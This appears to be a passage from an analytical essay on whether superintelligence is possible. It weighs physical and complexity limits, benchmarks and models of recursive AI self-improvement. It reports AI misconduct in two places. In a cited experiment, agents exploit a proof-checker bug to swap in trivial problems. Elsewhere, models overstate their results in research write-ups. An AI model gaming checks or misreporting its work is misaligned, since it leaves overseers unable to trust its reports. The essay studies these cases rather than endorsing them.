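The atomic bomb was developed fastest, although it began with the largest gap in knowledge. Once the discovery of fission filled that gap, a government at war paid for the rest of the work, so the project didn't need to sell intermediate products. Rockets had no such emergency for most of their history and relied on intermediate products. Nanotechnology had neither an emergency nor a series of marketable products leading to it. Chemists and chipmakers wanted tools such as better microscopes and finer lithography, but work on these led only part of the way to nanotechnology before going in other directions.

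The bomb project benefited from having a number that people could measure early. When Fermi's group found k to be 0.87, they knew how far they were from the 1 needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction, and they could check whether each purer batch of graphite brought them closer. Sceptics and enthusiasts could look at the same figure. The argument over nanotechnology had no comparable measure between 1992 and the Ottawa experiments, so the two sides kept disputing whether it was possible at all.

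Knowing such a number does not guarantee fast progress. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense a fusion fuel must be, and for how long, to produce more energy than it takes in. Physicists have measured their progress against his condition ever since, but it took until 2022 for a fusion experiment to release more energy than its lasers delivered to the target.

Three cases are also too few to estimate how often physically possible machines get built, and they are not a fair sample. People remember Tsiolkovsky because rockets worked, and Drexler chose rockets as his comparison for the same reason. A list of well-analysed machines that nobody ever built would be longer and much harder to compile.

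## The same step for AI: from the brain as an example to machines that do real work

The human brain is a stronger existence proof for AI than living cells were for Drexler's machines, because AI developers need only something that thinks, by whatever mechanism. A brain runs on about 20 watts and, as far as anyone can tell, obeys the same physics as everything else. Some arrangement of matter can therefore think as well as a person does.

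### Human level and far above it

That argument is strong, but only up to human level. Nobody has an example of a mind far above it, so people who expect one have to extrapolate, usually from the constraints on the brain. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a larger one would have needed more food. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second at most, about 2.5 million times slower than light. And evolution favoured people who left descendants, which rarely depended on mathematical ability. It would be an odd coincidence if these constraints had still produced the highest intelligence that physics allows.

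"Not the maximum" is a modest conclusion, though, since the maximum could be slightly higher or enormously higher. Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer who thinks the fear of superintelligence is a trap for clever people, set out what the full argument needs in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb. He took the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as his target and reduced its case to six premises:

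1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary piece of matter, which people could copy if they knew enough and had the technology.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, not of brains.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself, and it could do so again and again.

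The first two are enough to support human-level AI. Ceglowski supports the third by comparing a cheetah with a motorcycle. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle does. Evolution could produce a motorcycle only by producing people first. There may likewise be minds that evolution could not reach but people could build. He expects some natural limit, which might be twice human intelligence or sixty thousand times it, and calls where it lies "an empirical question that we don't know how to answer".

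This is a generous summary from a critic. The phrase "if they knew enough" in the second premise stands in for all the engineering that separates a possible machine from a feasible one. Ceglowski's example of copying a nervous system was OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm with 302 neurons. AI developers ended up training large networks on human writing instead of copying the brain.

The fifth premise conflates the speed of a transistor with the speed of a mind. A chip switches billions of times a second, but a system that needs trillions of operations for each word is not billions of times faster than a human speaker. Ceglowski adds that an electronic mind would have to redesign itself without going through school again. Copying partly solves this problem, because a copy of a trained system starts with everything the original had learned. The sixth premise, about self-improvement,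 also includes an implicit claim about motive.

### Physics, chaos and experiments

Several proposed limits would hold for any intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists the main ones, starting with fundamental physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections. If each passes a signal once a second, the brain's 20 watts works out at 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, about 70 million times the minimum. Even if every signal did the work of erasing a thousand bits, the brain would still use tens of thousands of times the minimum. This limit is therefore much too far away to stop anything near human level.

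The speed of light becomes a limit sooner. A message from the far side of the Earth takes at least a fifteenth of a second, during which a modern chip goes through some 200 million cycles, so a very large artificial mind would have to work more like an organisation than like one quick thinker.

Chaos limits prediction because small errors grow by a constant factor in each interval of time, so even much better measurements extend a forecast only a little. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, starting data a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller, because errors in small eddies double within hours. No intelligence will forecast next year's storms in detail. But chaos is much less of a hindrance to someone who can watch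 and respond as things change than to someone planning far ahead. A pilot who adjusts the controls every second or so can land in gusts that nobody could have predicted.

The need for experiments is a more serious limit, at least on speed. Suppose a project takes ten months, four of them spent waiting for cells to grow. Infinitely fast thinking would cut it to four months, making it 2.5 times as fast. A better researcher might finish even sooner by choosing more informative experiments, simulating some of them, or running many at once. But Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace real-world tests entirely. The psychologist Steven Pinker also stresses that knowledge comes from testing ideas against the world.

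These limits rule out an all-knowing or all-powerful machine, which few careful people predict. They would be reassuring only if they capped AI's abilities somewhere between human level and the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and nobody has shown that they do. Genewein and colleagues concede that one cannot tell from their list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1750.

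### Proved limits and assumed limits

Computational hardness seems a firmer limit because it comes from mathematics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group could mean trying an astronomical number of candidates, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

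P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. Tens of thousands of practical problems, including the search for friends, are linked so that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all.

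One of them is 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so exponential growth is unavoidable. A stronger version made a similar claim about the best achievable rate as the conditions get longer. Nobody had proved either version, but researchers derived many other limits by assuming them.

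Fortnow defended this practice in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He granted that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger version or in another assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove either soon.

AI settled both in the autumn of 2026, in opposite directions. On 16 October an internal Claude model found a method for 3-SAT that runs faster than every exponential of the kind the hypothesis describes. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model had no human input and produced 14 million tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI's model had independently reached a similar result, which the company announced ten days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both companies' proofs exist in a form that the proof checker Lean can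 verify.

Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from smaller factors, the running time is

2^(constant × n × log log n / √log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. But it shrinks very slowly. If we leave out the constant and use logarithms to base 2, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables, a 31-digit number.

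OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm brings no practical gain. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien used OpenAI's own parameters to show that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard technique in working 3-SAT software. The algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

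So an assumed limit was disproved without making anyone more powerful. The limits that researchers had derived from it lost their support, though Fortnow notes that they may still be true. That support was largely that many able people had failed to find a counterexample in 27 years. This was reasonable evidence when only people were searching, but it is weaker evidence about what a different kind of searcher will find.

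By contrast, the Unique Games Conjecture implies a limit on approximation. OpenAI's AI proved it, in a batch of results that Fortnow describes in *Open No More* (2026). Suppose you want to choose the fewest people such that every friendship in a network includes at least one of them. A simple method always finds a group at most twice as large as necessary. The conjecture implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee to do noticeably better on every network. The same batch contained a faster way to multiply matrices, in about n^2.25 steps. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports the matching proof, a month later, that no method can beat that exponent. A superintelligence would be subject to this proved limit too.

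P versus NP remains open. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and that he will not live to see a proof by a person or a machine, since a proof would have to rule out every possible algorithm, including every possible neural network. A reader replied that people might once have dismissed the prospect of proving Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres, since a proof had to rule out every denser arrangement, and that AI may soon do centuries of mathematics in months. Fortnow has some reason to be cautious about his prediction, since he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs for him within five years.

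But settling whether P equals NP might change less than it seems. A proof that they are equal could yield an algorithm too slow to use, and a proof that they differ would concern only the hardest cases. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow tells students that showing a problem to be hard in this sense used to be a reason to give up and is now a reason to try something else, since good software solves or approximates many of the instances people care about. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues note that computers play chess extremely well even though no computer will ever search the whole game.

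Codes are the main exception, because their designers choose problems that are hard in nearly every instance. With most ciphers in use, though, anyone who encrypts information to keep it from a superintelligence is relying on the underlying problem being hard, which nobody has proved.

### Paths beyond human level

Even if the known limits leave room for more capable AI, developers still need a way to build it. Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence should outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

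They also describe a theoretical top of the scale. An agent's score is its total expected reward across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The score is the sum of 2^(−K) × V, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes an environment and V is the agent's expected reward in it. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, is precisely defined, but no computer can run it. Programs can approximate it, but brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing for each small gain. The definition clarifies what "more intelligent" could mean far above human level, but it falls short even of Drexler's exploratory engineering because it is not a design.

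The report describes four routes, which may run in parallel: scaling up present methods, finding new ones, combining many human-level systems into groups, and using AI to improve AI. Scaling has the best record. Each year, the same computing has become about 1.5 times cheaper, investment has grown about 2.5 times, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together these multiply effective computing by roughly 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. But more computing does not translate directly into more intelligence. Strong chess programs search only a tiny part of the game, and most of their progress came from better selection of which moves to search.

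The route through groups is the most interesting for the possibility argument because it has its own existence proof. Research fields and large companies already do things that no individual could. If one human-level system exists, its owners can run a million copies, which need no separate training and can share what they learn. But copies may not combine their abilities as well as people do. Suppose ten reviewers each overlook a given mistake 20 percent of the time. If their lapses are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases, but ten copies whose lapses always coincide will all miss it 20 percent of the time. Genewein and colleagues treat the value of groups of near-identical systems as an open question.

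They also name seven possible bottlenecks, each with something that might overcome it.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good human-written text runs out | Simulations, practice, text that AI generates |
| Money, chips and energy | Spending cannot keep growing this fast | Earnings from AI, greater efficiency |
| Present methods | Large pretrained networks may not be enough | New methods, perhaps with AI's help |
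| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Many more artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human concepts may not form new ones | Learning from raw data and direct interaction |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to grade general work above human level | Automated tests, open-ended scientific goals |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to legal caps | Commercial and military competition |

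The report assigns no probabilities to these. It concludes that nobody can rule out continued acceleration, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast of it.

The evaluation problem has already appeared in an experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe. A group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some of the other agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the agents were making excellent progress in mathematics.

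### From test scores to finished work

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly a test can become too easy for AI systems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a computer can check. The best system scored about 5 percent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

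Someone already knew the answer to each of those problems. Open problems are a harder test. OpenAI's October batch settled 372 major ones, but Fortnow adds that the AI solved under 10 percent of those it was given, which suggests that it tried more than 3,700. An AI can get near-perfect marks on an exam and still solve fewer than one in ten open problems. The mathematicians who had posed the 372 found the success rate on open problems more startling than the exam marks.

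Mathematics is also unusually tidy. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on ordinary paid work, using 240 finished projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. Most came from professionals on the freelance site Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars, and some took more than 100 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must complete the whole project. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agree with each other more than 94 percent of the time.

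In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of freelance projects, or about six of the 230 that Mazeika and colleagues keep private. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, which would be 95 of the 230. GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but Anthropic's comparison puts it at only about 21 percent on the freelance projects.

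One explanation is that errors compound, as they did in the Ottawa carbon transfers. If a project has 20 independent parts and fails when any one of them fails, an agent that gets 83 percent of parts right completes about 2.5 percent of projects, and one that gets 96 percent right completes about 44 percent. With these invented figures, a moderate gain in reliability on each part greatly increases the share of projects completed. There is also more room left for improvement than the 96 percent figure suggests, because completing 90 percent of projects would take 99.5 percent reliability on each part.

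Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the index physical labour, projects that involve dealing with a client, work whose results take time to appear, and back-end programming, which their evaluators could not easily inspect. They also gave each brief enough information to finish the job, although finding out what the client wants is often a large part of the work. But the scoring gives no credit for a nearly finished product that a person could repair in an hour, so a company might save money with an agent that fails the test most of the time.

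Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared how programmers' use of AI affected several stages of software production, from writing code to publishing a product and attracting users. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

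| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Remote Labor Index | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | AI alone | AI alone | Programmers with AI |
| The task | A set problem with a known answer | A whole freelance project | Ordinary software production |
| Measure of success | The right answer | At least as good as a professional's work | Code, releases and downloads |
| Result | About 5% to 97.6% in 14 months | 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | Coding up by as much as 180%, releases by 30% |

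The gap between 180 and 30 percent could arise even if the extra code is good, because coding is only one part of getting a program to its users. The calculation about waiting for cells to grow applies here too. If coding makes up 36 percent of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, output rises by 30 percent. The true share may be different, and some of the extra activity may well be worthless. But the study measures how much AI helps an existing process in which people still make the decisions, check the work and sell the product. The time those jobs take would limit the gains from even an excellent AI coder, unless AI could do those jobs as well.

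### Which doubts are left

AI has now produced original ideas of some depth in mathematics, which a sceptic could say a few years ago that machines would never do because they only rearranged what people had written. AI is also no longer limited to short, neatly defined tasks, since agents now complete many projects that take a professional a day or more. METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can finish support this. Anthropic also reports that the new Claude models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems about black holes. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show what the models can do at their best, not how often they do it.

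One remaining question is how often AI succeeds at real work. The best agent still fell short on 59 percent of the freelance projects, even though these jobs came with complete instructions and required no negotiation. The tests also provide little evidence about work with people or physical things. Slow adoption by businesses is a separate issue, since it affects how much power AI gains more than whether anyone can build it.

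The deeper doubt is the abstraction barrier, an idea that Genewein and colleagues credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Present systems learned concepts such as force and causality from people, who had taken centuries to extract them from the world. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on what scientists knew before Newton would have arrived at general relativity. If they are right, AI might master everything expressible in human concepts and then have to advance at the pace of experimental science.

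The proofs of 2026 count somewhat against this, because mathematicians had the same concepts for decades without finding those proofs. But they don't settle the question, because mathematics is the field where the barrier would matter least. A proof needs no laboratory, and a checker can reject a bad one in minutes. We would have much stronger evidence that the method that reached human level can go far beyond it if AI extracted a law of nature from raw measurements, in terms no person had thought of, and experiments then confirmed it.

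## Whether AI progress can feed on itself

AI developers now use AI to write code and run experiments for the next generation of AI. If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI, a system slightly above human level might lead to one far above it with little further help from people. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and many arguments that AI will become much stronger depend on it.

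### Good's argument and the premise it needs

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, in a passage reprinted in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

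That does not follow, because Good did not say how much better each machine would be. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and designs one that scores 110. That machine designs one that scores 115, the next scores 117.5, and each gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 120.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument premise by premise:

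1. There will be AI at human level.
2. If there is AI at human level, there will be AI above human level.
3. If there is AI above human level, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers added to each premise the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war or a decision not to build them. He defended the second premise by arguing that developers will probably reach human-level intelligence by a method they can extend to build more intelligent systems. The developers of a neural network, for example, can make it larger or train it for longer. By contrast, having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can adjust the procedure to get steadily cleverer children.

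The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers based it on what he called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design the next system. If every system can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the first. As evidence, he compared Turing with an average person. The difference in their mental equipment was presumably small, but Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person designs nothing important.

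### Diminishing returns

David Thorstad, another philosopher, thinks this argument depends on a kind of growth that is very rare in science and engineering. Turing's advantage over other people is evidence only about a narrow range of ability, and Thorstad sees no reason to assume that the same relation holds for systems thousands of times more capable. He expects improvements to become harder to make, because researchers use up the easy ideas, a process with many parts speeds up only as much as its slowest part allows, and chips are approaching physical limits. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings.

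A computer scientist writing for CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, expressed the chess comparison mathematically. If a system improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, then one with an intelligence of 10,000 improves only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 100, and intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly over time. The writer finds it very plausible that designing machines works like this, but doesn't claim to know.

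The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Forethought points out that researchers could agree on how to rank every AI system by intelligence and still not know which numbers to give them. This is a problem for the Princeton formula and equally for Chalmers, whose thesis needs a scale on which "10 percent more intelligent" means something.

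Thorstad's point about ideas is much stronger, and economists have measured the effect. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But over those four decades or so, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only a little over four times, so each doubling of effort brought nearly five doublings of density. If the chips had designed their own successors, and had done twice as much research after each doubling of density, they would have improved much faster than the work got harder.

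So diminishing returns do not by themselves stop the loop. Whether it continues depends on how quickly the ability to do research grows compared with how quickly the research gets harder. Thorstad is also arguing against a strong claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. AI could make its own development several times faster and then level off, which would refute Good but still matter a great deal.

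### When each doubling comes faster

Recent work considers the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run, which is easier to count than intelligence. If better software halves the computing each researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Eth and Davidson (2025) use this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to ask what happens once AI can do all the research.

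The answer depends on the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of total research effort. The total includes all the research anyone has done so far. If r is 2, a doubling of total effort brings two doublings of software, so a single doubling of software requires total effort to rise by a factor of √2, or 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing that work, so it takes 1.41 / 2, or 0.71, times as long. In general, the time per doubling changes at each step by a factor of

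2^(1/r − 1)

This is less than 1 when r is above 1, and more than 1 when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months:

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed, compared with the last doubling | 1.41 times | 2 times | 2.69 times |
| Time needed, compared with the last doubling | 0.71 times | the same | 1.35 times |
| First three doublings, in months | 6, 4.2, 3 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 |
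| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 20 months | 5 years | 27 years |

With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings would take only 6 / (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. Nobody who uses such models expects infinite progress. The result means that something the model leaves out must limit progress before then. The threshold at r = 1 resembles the threshold at k = 1 in a nuclear chain reaction, except that below it progress slows down instead of dying out.

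The table also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. Economists who use Charles Jones's 1995 growth model relax this assumption by writing r as λ/β, where λ falls below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The model also includes only the number of copies of a researcher, not how intelligent each one is. Forethought therefore calls the result "a labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

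Published data do not settle whether r is above or below 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate r from two growth rates. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that each triples every year, which makes r equal to 1.

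But the estimates of efficiency growth that they collect vary widely. If we keep their assumption that research effort triples each year, one estimate for small models, a yearly gain of 1.5 times, gives an r of 0.4. The same researchers' estimate for the largest models, 2.5 times, gives 0.8. Two other estimates, 3.5 times and 10 times, give 1.1 and 2.1. The estimates differ partly because the lower ones cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, while the higher ones cover the whole process. Still, the evidence is compatible with both the fast and the slow column of the table, so it doesn't justify being sure of either.

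### Chips, experiments and training time

AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If software progress doubles the number of AI researchers but the stock of chips stays the same, twice as many researchers have to share the computing for experiments. They might make up for this by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

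Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can substitute for computing. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first version, labour substitutes easily for computing, so AI progress could keep feeding on itself with a fixed stock of chips. The second accounts for the growing size of the models that researchers have to experiment on. In that version, labour and computing are each of little use without the other, so a shortage of chips would stop AI progress from feeding on itself. Data on four companies over ten years are too limited to show which version is right.

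Better software may also need more chips before it brings any benefit. The gap between 1.5 and 2.5 times a year suggests that many recent improvements work best in very large models. In an extreme case, software progress would stop mattering soon after developers stopped adding computing power. But recent improvements may depend on large models because developers expected computing power to keep growing and had little reason to look for methods that work well without that growth. Such methods may exist.

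Developers will not hold the number of chips fixed. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. This feedback loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building factories and power stations.

Training time sets another limit. In the column where r is 2, the eleventh doubling would take less than six days, but training a large model takes weeks or months. Forethought calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and proves that capability cannot become infinite by any finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Growth can still be very fast when the generation time is fixed. If each trip takes three months and squares the system's capability, a capability of 2 becomes 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, also need no new training run.

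Each kind of improvement also has a limit. If software uses chips at 50 percent of their maximum speed, engineers can double that figure only once. If half the cost of training goes on steps that only people know how to improve, AI can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI cannot improve dominates.

Experiments in the physical world impose a firmer limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, compared simulated researchers who differed only in how well they chose what to test next. A researcher who always chose the best test could be at most ten times as fast as one who chose it a tenth of the time and otherwise guessed. This held however hard the problem was, because each test took both researchers equally long. When tests took a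 hundred times longer, even the perfect chooser needed about 95 times as long to finish. Luuk grants that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes most research on AI software. The result therefore applies less to AI speeding up its own development than to what a superintelligence could do afterwards in medicine or manufacturing.

### From delegated tasks to automated research

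The r model begins when AI does all the research. It helps to separate six steps leading up to that point and past it.

| Step | A plain meaning | What would be evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Task delegation | Researchers hand pieces of work to AI | How much they hand over |
| Task automation | AI finishes those pieces without help | Success rates without human intervention |
| Process automation | AI carries research from question to result | New methods that AI finds by itself |
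| Faster progress | AI improves at a higher rate than before | Capability measured over time |
| Self-improvement | A gain in AI helps to produce the next gain | The effect of better AI on research output |
| Explosion | Gains keep accelerating without outside help | Whether that effect outweighs the rising difficulty |

Researchers at AI companies delegate tasks to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher there used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates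 the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their value.

AI has automated some tasks but not all. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold eleven months later. This task has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check, but people still step in often on messier work. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

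The evidence for process automation is mixed. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent, which took 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

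Agents did much worse when they had to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique has an AI system teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 recovered 2 percent. The models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a problem for any company that plans to let AI report on its own research.

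The test is good evidence that these models could not replace a research team, but weaker evidence of how far behind they are, because it used a single human method. Researchers publish the ideas that worked, so the agents were compared with a successful idea rather than a typical week of human research.

Humans still mostly choose what to work on. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what agents write. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, the improvement over five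 months is more informative than the 64 percent itself, which does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress a great deal even if it never acquires good judgement, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The best evidence comes from METR, an evaluator that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. It investigated Anthropic from the inside and published its report in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

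Under Anthropic's safety policy, "dramatically accelerated progress" requires a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seems to have crossed that threshold already. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic would be well short of it.

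### How strong the loop is

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends partly on how the term is defined. Two of the nine economists wrote a note for METR on the competing definitions. Some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development, which has been happening for some time. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that develops its successor without people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses it for full automation, which has not happened.

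Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of people and chips stays fixed. This requires

r × s × c > 1

Here s is the proportional rise in research effort that comes with one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. The last term, c, is the number of points gained as software efficiency rises, estimated at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold rise, or about 4.5 per doubling. With r at 1, s must be above 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so a one-point gain, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, has to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

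They then estimate how much each point has raised output. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff guessed that AI had multiplied their output by four. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling the software's efficiency raises research output by just under half, but output would have to double for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

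The conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their output is only one input to research. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 percent. But an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year, so that r is 2.1, each point has to add only about 7 percent, and the loop may already be strong enough.

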